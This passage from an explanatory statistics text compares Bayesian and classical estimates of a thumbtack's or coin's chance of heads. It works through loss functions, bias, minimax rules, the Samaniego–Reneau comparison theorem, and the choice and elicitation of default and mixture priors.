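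With many flips, Bayesian and classical estimates nearly agree. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) state the general theorem in *The Bayesian Way* that, as the number of observations grows, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever the prior, as long as the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips and a flat prior, the posterior has mean 0.6996 and standard deviation 0.0145, while the classical estimate is 0.7 with an estimated standard deviation of 0.0145. The condition on the prior matters because a posterior can't give probability to values the prior rules out. *Bayes Rules!* describes a researcher whose prior gives no probability to any value above 0.25, and whose posterior would stay below 0.25 even after a billion observations.

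The weights are constant because the prior is a beta distribution. With the bag of three coins, the posterior mean after 7 heads in 10 is 0.627, as if the flips had a weight of 0.63. After 10 heads in 10 it is 0.742, as if they had a weight of 0.48, because the mean can never exceed 0.75. Sosa and colleagues describe a 1979 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker that for a wide class of models, only conjugate priors make the posterior mean a straight-line function of the data. Coin flips need a stronger condition. One flip has only two outcomes, and a straight line passes through any two points, so every prior gives a straight line at n = 1. We can conclude that the prior is a beta distribution only if it gives a straight line for every n.

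### Getting one number from the posterior

A Bayesian can make predictions from the whole posterior without an estimate, but people often want a single number. The best estimate depends on how bad each possible error would be.

Suppose the cost is the square of the error. For any guess g, the expected cost under the posterior is

posterior variance + (posterior mean - g)^2.

This is the same identity used for mean squared error, except that the average is over values of θ instead of data sets. The second term is zero when g is the posterior mean, so that guess minimizes the expected squared error. For Beta(8, 4), the expected squared error is 0.0171 at the posterior mean, 0.667, and 0.0182 at a guess of 0.7.

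If the loss is the distance between the guess and the true θ, the best guess is the median, the value with half the posterior probability on each side. Moving a guess slightly to the right increases the error for every θ to its left and reduces it by the same amount for every θ to its right, so the move lowers the expected loss as long as more than half the probability lies to the right. The median of Beta(8, 4) is 0.676.

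The lecture notes *Loss functions* (2017) explain that the peak of the posterior is the best guess when all wrong guesses are equally bad. The peak is at (a+h-1)/(a+b+n-2), provided a + h and b + t are both greater than 1. With the flat prior this is h/n, because the posterior then has the same shape as the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.7 is therefore also a Bayesian estimate for someone who has a flat prior and considers all wrong guesses equally bad.

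The peak has a defect that maximum likelihood does not share, which is that it depends on whether we work with θ or with the odds of heads, θ/(1-θ). The Beta(8, 4) distribution peaks at θ = 0.7, where the odds are 7/3, or 2.33, but the corresponding distribution over the odds peaks at 1.4. Density is probability per unit of length, and converting to odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which moves the highest point. The mean also changes, since the odds at the mean θ of 0.667 are 2, while the mean of the odds is 8/3. Of the three, only the median gives the same answer both ways, about 2.09.

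Other costs can lead to other estimates. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout (2016), in *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances*, note that the posterior mean is also best under relative entropy, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. They then worked out the best estimate under a cost based on how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. For ten coin flips, this estimate was closer to 0 or 1 than the posterior mean when nearly all the flips landed the same way. The posterior mean's expected cost was still within a tenth of a per cent of the minimum, and they recommend it for most purposes because it is much easier to calculate.

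Some distributions have no good single-number summary. Heckerman suggests a prior for the magic-shop tack that mixes three beta distributions, with probability 0.4 that the tack strongly favours heads, 0.4 that it strongly favours tails and 0.2 that it is ordinary. The mean and median of this prior are both 0.5, but it gives only about a 6 per cent probability that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

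## Which estimate comes closer to the true chance

After 7 heads in 10 flips, the classical estimate of θ is 0.7 and the posterior mean under a flat prior is 0.667. The posterior mean is closer if θ is below 0.683, and the classical estimate is closer if θ is above it. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that 0.667 is closer is 0.52, so these flips alone give little indication of which estimate is better. A comparison has to average over something, and Bayesian and classical statisticians average over different things.

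### Two averages

The squared errors of an estimation rule form a table with a row for every possible θ and a column for every number of heads from 0 to 10. Each cell holds the rule's squared error if that θ is true and that many heads come up. A classical statistician averages along a row, weighting each column by its probability given θ, to get the rule's mean squared error at that θ. A Bayesian averages down only the column for the observed 7 heads, weighting each row by the posterior.

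Heckerman drew the same contrast in 1997. Bayesians object that there is only one data set, which means that only one column of the table ever happens. Kadane (2020) writes that sampling theory, another name for the classical approach, "reverses what is random and what is fixed."

Classical statisticians reply that a row average holds whatever anyone believes. After ten flips, h/n has a typical error of at most 0.158 for every θ, with no prior involved. The column average is only as good as the prior behind its weights. A rule's record also matters in a single case. *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012) argues that if a procedure had little chance of finding a flaw in a claim, its failure to find one is poor evidence for the claim. The rule "always 0.5" is an extreme example in estimation, because it is exactly right about a fair coin but its answer gives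 no information about the coin.

Heckerman reports a different classical argument, that people often cannot assess a sufficiently accurate prior. Heckerman thinks that both methods are self-consistent and that people should use whichever suits the task, but that they have used the Bayesian one too little.

Given a prior, we can also average over the whole table, in either order. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout call the result the Bayes risk. The posterior mean has the smallest average squared error in every column, so it also has the smallest average over the table. So if the organizer of a contest draws θ from a known distribution, a Bayesian who uses that distribution as the prior will win on average. This does not show how the rules compare at a particular θ, which is what matters to somebody with one tack.

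### The error of an add-constant rule

With a Beta(a, b) prior the posterior mean is (h+a)/(n+a+b). Write k for a + b, the number of imaginary flips, and m for a/(a+b), the prior guess at θ. Over repeated experiments h averages nθ, so the estimate averages (nθ + km)/(n + k). Subtracting θ gives the bias:

k(m-θ)/(n+k).

Adding a constant to h leaves its variance at nθ(1-θ), and dividing by n + k divides the variance by (n+k)^2. Adding the squared bias gives

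mean squared error = [nθ(1-θ) + k^2(m-θ)^2]/(n+k)^2.

When k is 0, this is θ(1-θ)/n, the mean squared error of h/n. Raising k reduces the variance and, unless the guess m is exactly right, increases the bias.

The flat prior has k = 2 and m = 1/2, which gives the add-one rule, (h+1)/(n+2). For ten flips its mean squared error is [1 + 6θ(1-θ)]/144, compared with θ(1-θ)/10 for h/n. The two errors are equal when θ(1-θ) = 10/84, or θ is about 0.138 or 0.862. Between those values the add-one rule has the smaller error, and outside them h/n does.

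After ten flips, the add-one rule has a smaller mean squared error than h/n for 72 per cent of the possible values of θ, but those may not be the relevant values. An engineer estimating how often a reliable component fails is working near θ = 0, where h/n does best. If a tack can never land heads, h/n always gives 0, which is correct, while the add-one rule gives 1/12 after ten flips.

### The best worst case

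The minimax approach judges a rule by its error at the θ where it does worst. For h/n the worst case is a fair coin, and for ten flips the error there is 0.025. To see how far an add-constant rule can reduce this figure, take a prior centred on one half. Since (1/2 - θ)^2 equals 1/4 - θ(1-θ), the top line of the error formula becomes

k^2/4 + (n - k^2)θ(1-θ).

Consider a rule that adds k/2 heads and k/2 tails to the observed counts, then takes the proportion of heads. If k^2 = n, where n is the number of flips, the rule's mean squared error is the same for every true chance of heads θ. After h heads, the estimate is (h + √n/2)/(n + √n), and the mean squared error is 1/(4(√n+1)^2). For ten flips, the rule adds 1.58 heads and 1.58 tails, and its mean squared error is 0.0144. After 7 heads in 10, it estimates 0.652.

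| True chance θ | Error of h/n | Error of add-one rule | Error of minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0144 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.0090 | 0.0107 | 0.0144 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0144 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.0210 | 0.0157 | 0.0144 |
| 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0144 |

No rule of any kind has a lower worst-case error than the constant-error rule. That rule is the posterior mean for the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2), so no rule has a smaller average error under that prior. If another rule had an error below 0.0144 at every θ, its average error would also be below 0.0144, which is impossible. The classical criterion therefore leads to a Bayesian estimate. More generally, Ferrie and Blume-Kohout explain that there is a "least favorable" prior whose Bayes estimate is minimax under weak conditions. This prior makes the best rule's average error as large as possible.

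This prior would be an odd belief to hold, though, because it depends on the number of flips. It is Beta(1.58, 1.58) for ten flips, Beta(5, 5) for a hundred and Beta(50, 50) for ten thousand, but planning a longer experiment is no evidence that the tack is closer to fair. The rule also becomes less attractive as n grows. With ten flips it beats h/n for θ between 0.175 and 0.825, but with 1,000 flips only between about 0.38 and 0.62. In the longer experiment, its error at θ = 0.9 is 2.6 times that of h/n, while its worst-case error is only 6 per cent lower.

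Less extreme priors also improve the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues work out which values of a and b give a smaller maximum error than h/n. For ten flips and a Beta(a, a) prior, this holds for any a below about 2.31, which includes the flat prior. Beta(10, 10) is far outside this range, and its error reaches 0.111 when θ is 0 or 1.

No column in the table has the smallest error in every row. De Luca (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model*, notes that, under mild conditions, every Bayes estimate is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For a tack and a beta prior, the reason is that a rule that beat the posterior mean in this way would have a smaller average error under the prior, and no rule does. Admissibility is a weak recommendation, however, because always estimating 0.5 is also admissible.

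### When a prior guess helps

The prior guess helps at a particular θ if the add-constant rule's error is smaller than that of h/n:

[nθ(1-θ) + k^2(m-θ)^2]/(n+k)^2 < θ(1-θ)/n.

Multiply both sides by n(n+k)^2. The left side becomes n^2θ(1-θ) + nk^2(m-θ)^2, and the right side becomes (n^2 + 2nk + k^2)θ(1-θ). The n^2 terms cancel, and dividing what remains by nk^2 gives

(m-θ)^2 < θ(1-θ)(1/n + 2/k).

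Suppose the prior is Beta(10, 10), a guess of 0.5 with the weight of 20 flips, and the data are ten real flips. If θ is 0.7, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042, so the prior helps slightly. The mean squared error is 0.0201 with the prior and 0.0210 without it. Even this small improvement is surprising, since the guess is off by 0.2 and has twice the weight of the data.

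If θ is 0.9, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.018. The mean squared error is now 0.072, eight times that of h/n. A person with this prior who saw 9 heads in 10 flips would estimate 0.633, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.087, so the true value would be three posterior standard deviations above the estimate. Classical statisticians worry about this kind of error. The posterior standard deviation measures uncertainty on the assumption that the prior is sound, so it doesn't show whether the prior is bad.

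The same guess with less weight would not have increased the error. For a tack with θ = 0.9 and a guess of 0.5, the condition holds for any k below about 1.19. With k = 1, the error is 0.00876, slightly less than the 0.009 for h/n.

The condition is a special case of a theorem by Francisco Samaniego and Dana Reneau. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review a form of the theorem that also covers other problems. Let w be the weight of the data in the Bayesian estimate, here n/(n+k), and let d be the distance between the guess and the truth, measured in standard deviations of the classical estimate. The Bayesian estimate has the smaller error exactly when d² < (1+w)/(1-w).

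Since the right side is never below 1, a guess within one standard deviation of the truth helps whatever weight it gets, even if the Bayesian ignores the data entirely. For ten flips and θ = 0.7, any guess between 0.555 and 0.845 meets this condition. The right side also grows without limit as w approaches 1, so any wrong guess still helps if its weight is small enough. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that the Bayesian does worse only when both "misguided" and "stubborn", meaning that the guess is poor and gets too much weight.

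This is a strong point for the Bayesian side, but how small the weight must be depends on θ, which matters for tacks. With a guess of 0.5 and a θ of 0.99, k has to be below about 0.08, and this limit shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. No fixed weight is small enough for every tack, and a person who does not know θ cannot check whether a prior's weight is small enough.

Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, use squared error to compare a Bayesian with a frequentist who uses the best classical rule. The true chance θ comes from a "true prior" that neither statistician knows, and the Bayesian's "operational prior" may differ from it. The true prior may put all its probability on a single θ, as in the cases above, or it may describe a bag of tacks, in which case we average both sides of the condition over the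 tacks in the bag.

Suppose the chances in the bag are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (θ - 1/2)^2 is then 1/12 and the average of θ(1-θ) is 1/6. For ten flips and a guess of 0.5, the condition becomes 1/12 < (1/6)(1/10 + 2/k), which holds for every k below 5. The correct weight is 2, so the Bayesian can give the guess more than twice the correct weight and still have the smaller average squared error. With the correct weight, the same is true for any guess between about 0.18 and 0.82.

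Samaniego and Reneau concluded from theoretical and empirical results that the choice of method depends on the quality of the available prior information, and that each method does better in different circumstances. In the closing chapter of a later book, *Fatherly Advice* (2010), Samaniego describes an "evolving appreciation for Bayesian methods" but still doubts that they suit every problem. This fits the arithmetic, since someone who knows roughly how tacks behave can gain by giving that knowledge modest weight, but can't use the theorem to find out how good the knowledge is.

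The stakes also shrink as flips accumulate. Hjort and Fenstad, in *Second order asymptotics*, a paper from the 1990s, give a formula that expresses the difference in flips. In large samples, the number of extra flips an add-constant rule needs to match the mean squared error of h/n approaches

k^2(m-θ)^2/(θ(1-θ)) - 2k.

The add-one rule, which comes from a flat prior, needs about 3.2 fewer flips than the observed proportion of heads to reach the same mean squared error when θ is 0.7, and about 3.1 more when θ is 0.9. The difference stays at roughly three flips whether the experiment has a hundred flips or a million.

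### Why a posterior mean is biased

The bias of an add-constant rule, k(m-θ)/(n+k), is zero only when θ equals m, the prior guess. Priors outside the beta family do not avoid bias either. To show this, we can assume that T, the posterior mean under some prior, is unbiased, and average the product Tθ over all θs and data sets in two ways, first by averaging over the data sets for each θ, and then by averaging over the θs for each data set.

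Along a row θ is constant and T averages θ, because we have supposed it unbiased. The row's average of Tθ is therefore θ^2, and the average over the table is the average of θ^2. Down a column T is constant and θ averages T, because that is what a posterior mean is. The column's average of Tθ is T^2, and the average over the table is the average of T^2. So the averages of Tθ, θ^2 and T^2 are all equal, and

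average of (T-θ)^2 = average of T^2 - 2 × average of Tθ + average of θ^2 = 0.

T would have to equal θ without error. But when θ is strictly between 0 and 1, every sequence of flips is possible, so T would have to give the same answer after ten heads as after ten tails. A rule that always gives the same answer is biased for every other θ, which contradicts the assumption that T is unbiased. The only exception is a prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0 and θ = 1. Someone with that prior is sure the tack always lands the same way and learns θ from one flip.

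Haldane's prior, the limit of Beta(a, b) as a and b go to zero, comes closest to being an exception. It adds no imaginary flips, so its posterior mean is h/n. Its density is proportional to 1/(θ(1-θ)), and the area under it between 0 and 1 is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution and the averages in the proof do not exist. The same pattern appears in simulations. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023), on estimating how many events in a data set are genuine signals, reports a small bias in the Bayes estimates under every prior except Haldane's.

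A Bayesian need not mind the bias, because the posterior mean is correct on average among tacks that give the same number of heads. Tacks from the evenly spread bag that land heads 7 times in 10 have an average chance of 0.667, so h/n is too high for this group by 0.033. Over many repeats of ten flips of a single tack with θ = 0.7, h/n is right on average, while the add-one rule averages 0.667, which is too low by 0.033. The proof shows that, apart from the trivial priors, no rule can be right on average in both ways.

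### Other ways to score an error

The comparisons so far have used squared error, which penalizes large errors heavily. We can instead count how often each estimate is closer to θ. When θ = 0.7 and n = 10, h/n is closer in 47 per cent of experiments, the add-one rule is closer in 43 per cent, and they tie in the other 10 per cent. The add-one rule still has a mean squared error a quarter smaller, because h/n is closer only when 6 or 7 heads come up and both estimates are good, while the cases where the add-one rule is closer include the unusual counts that produce large errors.

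Squared error also counts a miss of 0.01 the same at every θ, but when estimating failure rates, mistaking 0.001 for 0.011 is much worse than mistaking 0.5 for 0.51. Nguyen and colleagues examine a loss that allows for this by dividing the squared error by θ(1-θ). The expected error of h/n is then exactly 1/n for every θ. The expected error of the posterior mean under any Beta(a, b) prior with a and b above zero grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. With ten flips, the add-one rule's expected error is 0.069 at θ = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for h/n, but it rises to 0.74 at θ = 0.99 and 7.0 at θ = 0.999.

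At any given θ, the same rule is better under both losses, because the new loss divides both rules' errors by the same number. The add-one rule is still better for θ between 0.138 and 0.862. But the new loss changes how much each row counts, so the add-one rule, which has the better worst case under squared error, has an infinitely bad one under the weighted loss.

The weighted loss does not favour classical over Bayesian statistics, because h/n is also the Bayes estimate for this loss under a flat prior. A Bayesian who cares about the weighted loss should replace the posterior mean with the average of θ under the posterior multiplied by 1/(θ(1-θ)). Under a flat prior, the posterior has the shape θ^h(1-θ)^t, so the product has the shape θ^(h-1)(1-θ)^(t-1). This is the shape of Beta(h, t), whose mean is h/n. (If all the flips land the same way, the expected loss is finite only for an estimate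 of 1 after all heads or 0 after all tails, which is again h/n.) This estimate is unbiased, which is consistent with the proof above because that proof concerns posterior means. It is also minimax here, by the argument used for the minimax rule, because its expected weighted loss is the same for every θ.

The best constant depends on the loss. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout used a loss based on how hard it is to tell the estimated coin from the true one. Among symmetric beta priors, they found that about Beta(0.44, 0.44) gave the lowest worst-case loss, almost regardless of the number of flips. When they kept the same loss but reported the posterior mean, the best constant was about 0.26. Under squared error, the best constant is 1.58 at ten flips and increases with n.

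Hjort and Fenstad count misses instead of averaging errors. Choose a small tolerance, keep flipping indefinitely, recalculate the estimate after each flip, and count how many times it is off by more than the tolerance. They calculated how many more or fewer misses an add-constant rule should expect than h/n as the tolerance shrinks to zero. For a prior centred on one half, the difference is

k(k - 4/3)(θ - 1/2)^2/(θ(1-θ)) - 2k.

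When k = 4/3 the first term disappears, so the rule (h + 2/3)/(n + 4/3) should make 8/3, or about 2.67, fewer misses than h/n whatever θ is. A larger k does better near θ = 1/2, but the first term then grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. A smaller k saves fewer misses at θ = 1/2. By this criterion, adding 2/3 to the counts of both heads and tails gives the best worst case.

With θ = 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.01, h/n makes about 2,100 misses on average, and the better rule avoids only roughly one in 800 of them. The result is also less certain for coins than for measurements on a continuous scale, because the formula relies on an approximation that treats the number of heads as continuous, when it can only be a whole number. Hjort and Fenstad acknowledge this gap, suggest getting around it by slightly blurring each flip's score, and say that the better rule "seemingly" makes 2.667 fewer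 misses on average.

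## Where the prior comes from

Suppose a thumbtack lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and so does an ordinary coin. The classical estimate is 0.7 for both. Stanford's lecture slide *Is MLE all we need?* presents these results with the question of whether students would place the same bet on the next toss of each. Few people would, and a prior can express why. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the tack's posterior mean is 0.667. With Beta(100, 100), which amounts to having seen 100 heads in 200 earlier flips, the coin's posterior mean is 107/210, or 0.510. Under these estimates, a 60-cent bet that returns 1 dollar on heads would gain about 7 cents on average on the tack and lose about 9 cents on the coin.

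The evidence on coins would justify an even stronger prior. Bartoš and colleagues found no sign that the share of heads varied between their 44 kinds of coin. To test for a heads bias, they used the prior Beta(5000, 5000), reasoning that any such bias is probably very small. With that prior, 7 heads in 10 tosses give an estimate of 0.5002.

An unfamiliar tack has no such record. Someone with results from many other tacks could estimate a prior from them, as the next section explains. Everyone else has to use a default prior or work out what they believe about this tack.

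### Three default priors

A default prior is meant for people with no opinion about the tack. The oldest is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which Bayes and later Laplace used. It is appealing because it treats every value of θ alike. Stanford's *Bayes' Ball Statistics* recounts that Bayes pictured a ball thrown on a table, equally likely to stop anywhere. The ball's position, measured from 0 at one side to 1 at the other, represents θ. Further balls represent flips, and each counts as heads if it stops on the 0 side of the first ball.

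In this picture, ten further balls make eleven in all, and the first is equally likely to be in any place in the order from one side to the other. The number of heads is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, with a probability of 1/11 each. This matches the earlier figures for 7 heads, since there are 120 such sequences, each with a probability of 1/1320 under the flat prior, and 120/1320 = 1/11.

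Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge professor, proposed a different default in 1946. CUSO's *Bayes I*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as the prior proportional to the square root of the information in one observation. To find the information in a flip, take the logarithm of the probability of the result, find its slope as θ changes, square the slope, and average over heads and tails. The slope is 1/θ for heads and -1/(1-θ) for tails, so the average is

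θ × 1/θ^2 + (1-θ) × 1/(1-θ)^2 = 1/(θ(1-θ)).

The square root of the information has the shape of Beta(1/2, 1/2). The information is large when θ is near 0 or 1, where h/n scatters least, so the prior gives those regions more weight. If we stretch the scale of θ so that the scatter of h/n is about the same everywhere, Jeffreys' prior is flat on the stretched scale.

The third default is Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), which adds no imaginary flips. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) describes each of the three priors as flat on a different scale, and concludes from this that researchers disagree about which one represents ignorance.

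| Prior | Flat on the scale of | Estimate after 7 heads in 10 | Estimate after 10 heads in 10 | Prior probability that θ is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | θ | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.02 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | arcsin(2θ-1) | 0.682 | 0.955 | 0.13 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | log of the odds | 0.700 | 1 | 1, in the limit |

The last column is hard to reconcile with calling Jeffreys' or Haldane's prior uninformative. Jeffreys' prior gives a 13 per cent probability to a thumbtack's landing the same way at least 99 times in 100, which nobody who has watched one fall would do. Haldane's prior is more extreme, since even the milder Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives more than 95 per cent of its probability to such tacks.

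Heckerman wrote in 1997 that Beta(0, 0) encodes "minimum information". In the 2023 retrospective, Heckerman called this "a supposition that remains debated". The argument for it is that the posterior's parameters are just the counts of heads and tails. But *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) points out that the posterior is a proper distribution only after at least one head and one tail. After ten heads and no tails, the area under the curve is infinite, so the estimate of 1 in the table is only a limit.

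An estimate of 1 is also a poor guide to action. Ferrie and Blume-Kohout (2012), in *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin*, note that estimating the chance of heads as 0 may imply a willingness to bet against heads at infinite odds. Likewise, estimating it as 1 after ten heads may imply the same willingness to bet against tails. For the next flip, the uniform prior gives tails a probability of 1/12, Jeffreys' prior gives 1/22, and Haldane's gives 0.

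The two authors also criticized the uniform prior, for which they found little justification except convenience. A uniform distribution is natural on an infinite line, where shifting every point by the same amount changes nothing, but the range from 0 to 1 has ends. They describe Jeffreys' prior as the de facto standard, and it also does well by a classical test. When they measured error by relative entropy, the add-constant rule with the smallest worst-case error in large samples added about 0.509 to each count, close to the 0.5 that Jeffreys' prior adds.

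A person who starts with any of the three priors cannot come to believe that a tack always lands heads, because none of them gives any probability to θ being exactly 1 (except Haldane's, in the limit). *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) credits Jeffreys with noticing, more than a century ago, that a prior may need a lump of probability at that point. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.1 to "always heads" and spreads the other 0.9 evenly. Ten heads in ten flips have a probability of 1 under the lump and 1/11 under the flat part, so the lump's posterior probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/11), or 0.55. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 0.9625, and a single tail would reduce the lump's probability to zero.

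### Flat on which scale?

The standard objection to the uniform prior is that whether a prior is flat depends on which quantity we choose to measure. Suppose three people know nothing about a tack. The first adopts a flat prior for θ. The second plays a game that pays when two flips both land heads, so adopts a flat prior for θ^2. The third is interested in two tails and adopts a flat prior for (1-θ)^2. Translated back to θ, the last two priors are Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, the three people estimate θ as 0.667, 0.692 and 0.615, even though they have the same data and claim the same ignorance.

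A flat prior for θ is not flat for the odds of heads, θ/(1-θ). It gives a probability of 1/2 to odds between 0 and 1, 1/6 to odds between 1 and 2, and 1/12 to odds between 2 and 3. A flat prior for the odds could not exist, because the odds have no upper limit and the area under the curve would be infinite. O'Reilly's *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, an extract from a statistics textbook, states the principle behind the objection to flat priors, that ignorance about a chance presumably implies ignorance about any function of it. According to the same extract, Bayes seems to have had doubts about the uniform prior, and these were part of the reason his paper came out only after his death.

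The way outcomes are sorted can cause the same trouble. Suppose someone records tails separately for the left and right halves of the table, so that there are three outcomes, and adds one imaginary flip to each. The estimate of θ after 7 heads in 10 falls to 8/13, or 0.615, although nothing about the tack has changed. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a set of lecture slides, lists several requirements for a prior that expresses ignorance, one of which is that the estimate should not depend on how outcomes are sorted. Haldane's prior is the only usual default that meets this requirement, and Bernard finds no default that meets them all.

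Jeffreys designed his rule to avoid the objection by giving the same beliefs whichever scale a person starts from. If we apply the rule to φ = θ^2 instead of θ, the slope of the log-probability is divided by the rate at which φ changes with θ. The information is the average squared slope, so its square root is divided by that rate once. A probability density is also divided by that rate when we move from θ to φ.

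*Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) also derives Beta(1/2, 1/2), as the prior that leaves the most information to be learned from the data. By that standard the uniform prior is informative, although the paper found that the two gave similar posterior variances by n = 10. Neither argument makes Jeffreys' prior a description of ignorance, since it gives a 13 per cent probability to tacks with extreme chances of heads. Jeffreys' rule also gives a different prior if the plan for when to stop flipping changes.

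A defender of the uniform prior can answer with Bayes's balls. The claim that every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable in ten flips is about the flips, so it stays the same if we describe the tack by θ^2 or by the odds. If a person believes the same for every number of flips, only the uniform prior for θ fits. This is a better argument than the one from flatness, but it rests on a definite opinion rather than on ignorance. Someone who holds that opinion must think ten heads in ten flips as probable as five, whereas with a fair coin five heads are 252 times as probable as ten.

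The objection doesn't apply to people who use a prior to report what they believe. If their beliefs about θ are flat, their beliefs about θ^2 are not, just as a flat distribution for the side of a square gives an uneven one for its area. But people without definite beliefs also want to use Bayesian methods, and *Objective Priors* (2011) describes several criteria for constructing default priors for them. Statisticians have not agreed on a default. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) looked for one that they could generally recommend for the related problem of choosing which variables belong in a model, and did not find one.

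### Asking a person

The alternative to a default prior is to base the prior on somebody's opinion. The BUGS Book's *Prior distributions* warns against treating the prior as an embarrassment and says that it "needs to be squarely addressed". Heckerman gives two methods for turning opinions about a tack into a beta distribution.

The method of imagined future data uses the probability wheel twice. Suppose the subject's degree of belief in heads on the first flip is 0.6. The interviewer then asks the subject to imagine that the first flip landed heads, and repeats the exercise for the second flip. Suppose the answer is 0.65. For a Beta(a, b) prior these two numbers are a/(a+b) and (a+1)/(a+b+1). Writing p for the first answer and q for the second, and solving for the sum, gives

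a + b = (1-q)/(q-p) = 0.35/0.05 = 7.

So a = 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and b = 2.8. After 7 heads in 10, this person's estimate is 11.2/17, or 0.659.

The rules of probability require the subject's first answer, 0.6, to equal the average of the answers after a head and after a tail, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. Since the answer after a head was 0.65, the answer after a tail must be 0.525. A subject who says 0.6 after a tail has contradicted the earlier answers and needs to reconsider. This check works for any prior, so it can't show whether a beta distribution fits. To find that out, the interviewer has to ask about the third flip after two imagined heads, for which Beta(4.2, 2.8) gives 6.2/9, or 0.689.

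The weakness is that the formula divides by a small difference, so small changes in the answers can change a + b a lot. Suppose the second answer had been 0.62 instead of 0.65. Then a + b would be 19. If the subject could not tell 0.62 from 0.61 or 0.63, a + b could be anywhere from 12 to 39. Heckerman's method helps by allowing more than one imagined flip. After ten imagined heads in a row, the prior with a + b = 39 gives heads a probability of 0.68 and the one with a + b = 12.3 gives 0.78, a difference that people can notice.

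In the method of equivalent samples, the subject expresses their knowledge as the results of an imagined set of flips. Someone might say, "I know about as much as if I had seen this tack land heads 12 times in 20." Starting from Beta(0, 0), this gives a prior of Beta(12, 8), and the estimate after 7 real heads in 10 flips would be 19/30, or 0.633. Someone who represents ignorance by Beta(1, 1) would instead reach a prior of Beta(13, 9) and an estimate of 0.625, so the choice of starting point matters little here. It matters a great deal when the subject's knowledge is equivalent to only one flip.

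### Several kinds of tack

No beta distribution fits the magic-shop tack well. In full, the mixture that Heckerman suggests for it is

0.4 Beta(20, 1) + 0.4 Beta(1, 20) + 0.2 Beta(2, 2).

Flips provide evidence about which kind of tack is in the packet as well as about θ.

Suppose the first three flips land heads. To update the prior, treat the three kinds like the three coins in the bag. A Beta(a, b) tack lands heads three times running with probability

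a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × (a+2)/(a+b+2).

For Beta(20, 1) this is 20/21 × 21/22 × 22/23, or 20/23. Each kind's beta distribution also gains three heads.

| Kind of tack | Prior | Probability of three heads | Product | Posterior | Updated distribution | Its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours heads | 0.4 | 0.8696 | 0.3478 | 0.896 | Beta(23, 1) | 0.958 |
| Favours tails | 0.4 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Beta(4, 20) | 0.167 |
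| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 | 0.103 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.714 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.3881 | 1 | | |

The probability of heads on the fourth flip is 0.933, the average of the last column weighted by the posterior. With a flat prior it would be 0.8. The buyer's probability of heads started at 0.5 and rose to 0.851 after one head, because that head nearly ruled out the tacks weighted towards tails.

The running data of 7 heads and 3 tails raise the probability of an ordinary tack from 0.2 to 0.72 and give an estimate of 0.707 for θ. This is above the observed share of heads, 0.7, even though the prior mean is 0.5. A single beta prior cannot produce such an estimate, because its posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the observed share.

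### When nobody can supply an accurate prior

The examples above partly support the classical objection that people often cannot assess an accurate prior. A subject who hesitates between 0.61 and 0.63 on the wheel has not determined whether the prior is equivalent to 12 flips or 39, and someone had to make up eight numbers for the magic-shop prior.

One reply is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with every prior that seems reasonable and checks whether the decision changes. For 7 heads in 10, the three defaults, the magic-shop mixture, Beta(4.2, 2.8) and Beta(12, 8) all give estimates between 0.633 and 0.707. Someone using any of these six priors would pay 60 cents for the dollar bet on heads, so the choice among them doesn't affect the decision at that price. At 65 cents, the person with Beta(12, 8) would refuse. Someone with Beta(10, 10) or Beta(100, 100) would refuse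 at either price.

This check can show that a disagreement over priors doesn't matter. When the disagreement does matter, the check shows where it lies but doesn't resolve it. It covers only the priors that somebody thought of trying. The 2018 paper on the impact of priors offers a more systematic comparison. It bounds the distance between the posteriors from two priors, measured as how far, on average, one would have to move the probability in one curve to turn it into the other. For the uniform and Haldane priors and 7 heads in 10 tosses, this distance is at least 0.033, the gap between the posterior means.

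### How fast the prior fades

A more common reply is that the data eventually outweigh the prior, whose weight in the posterior mean shrinks with more flips. This table gives the estimates of two people who see heads 70 per cent of the time.

| Flips | Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | Estimate with Beta(100, 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.510 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.567 | 0.129 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.033 |
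| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.004 |

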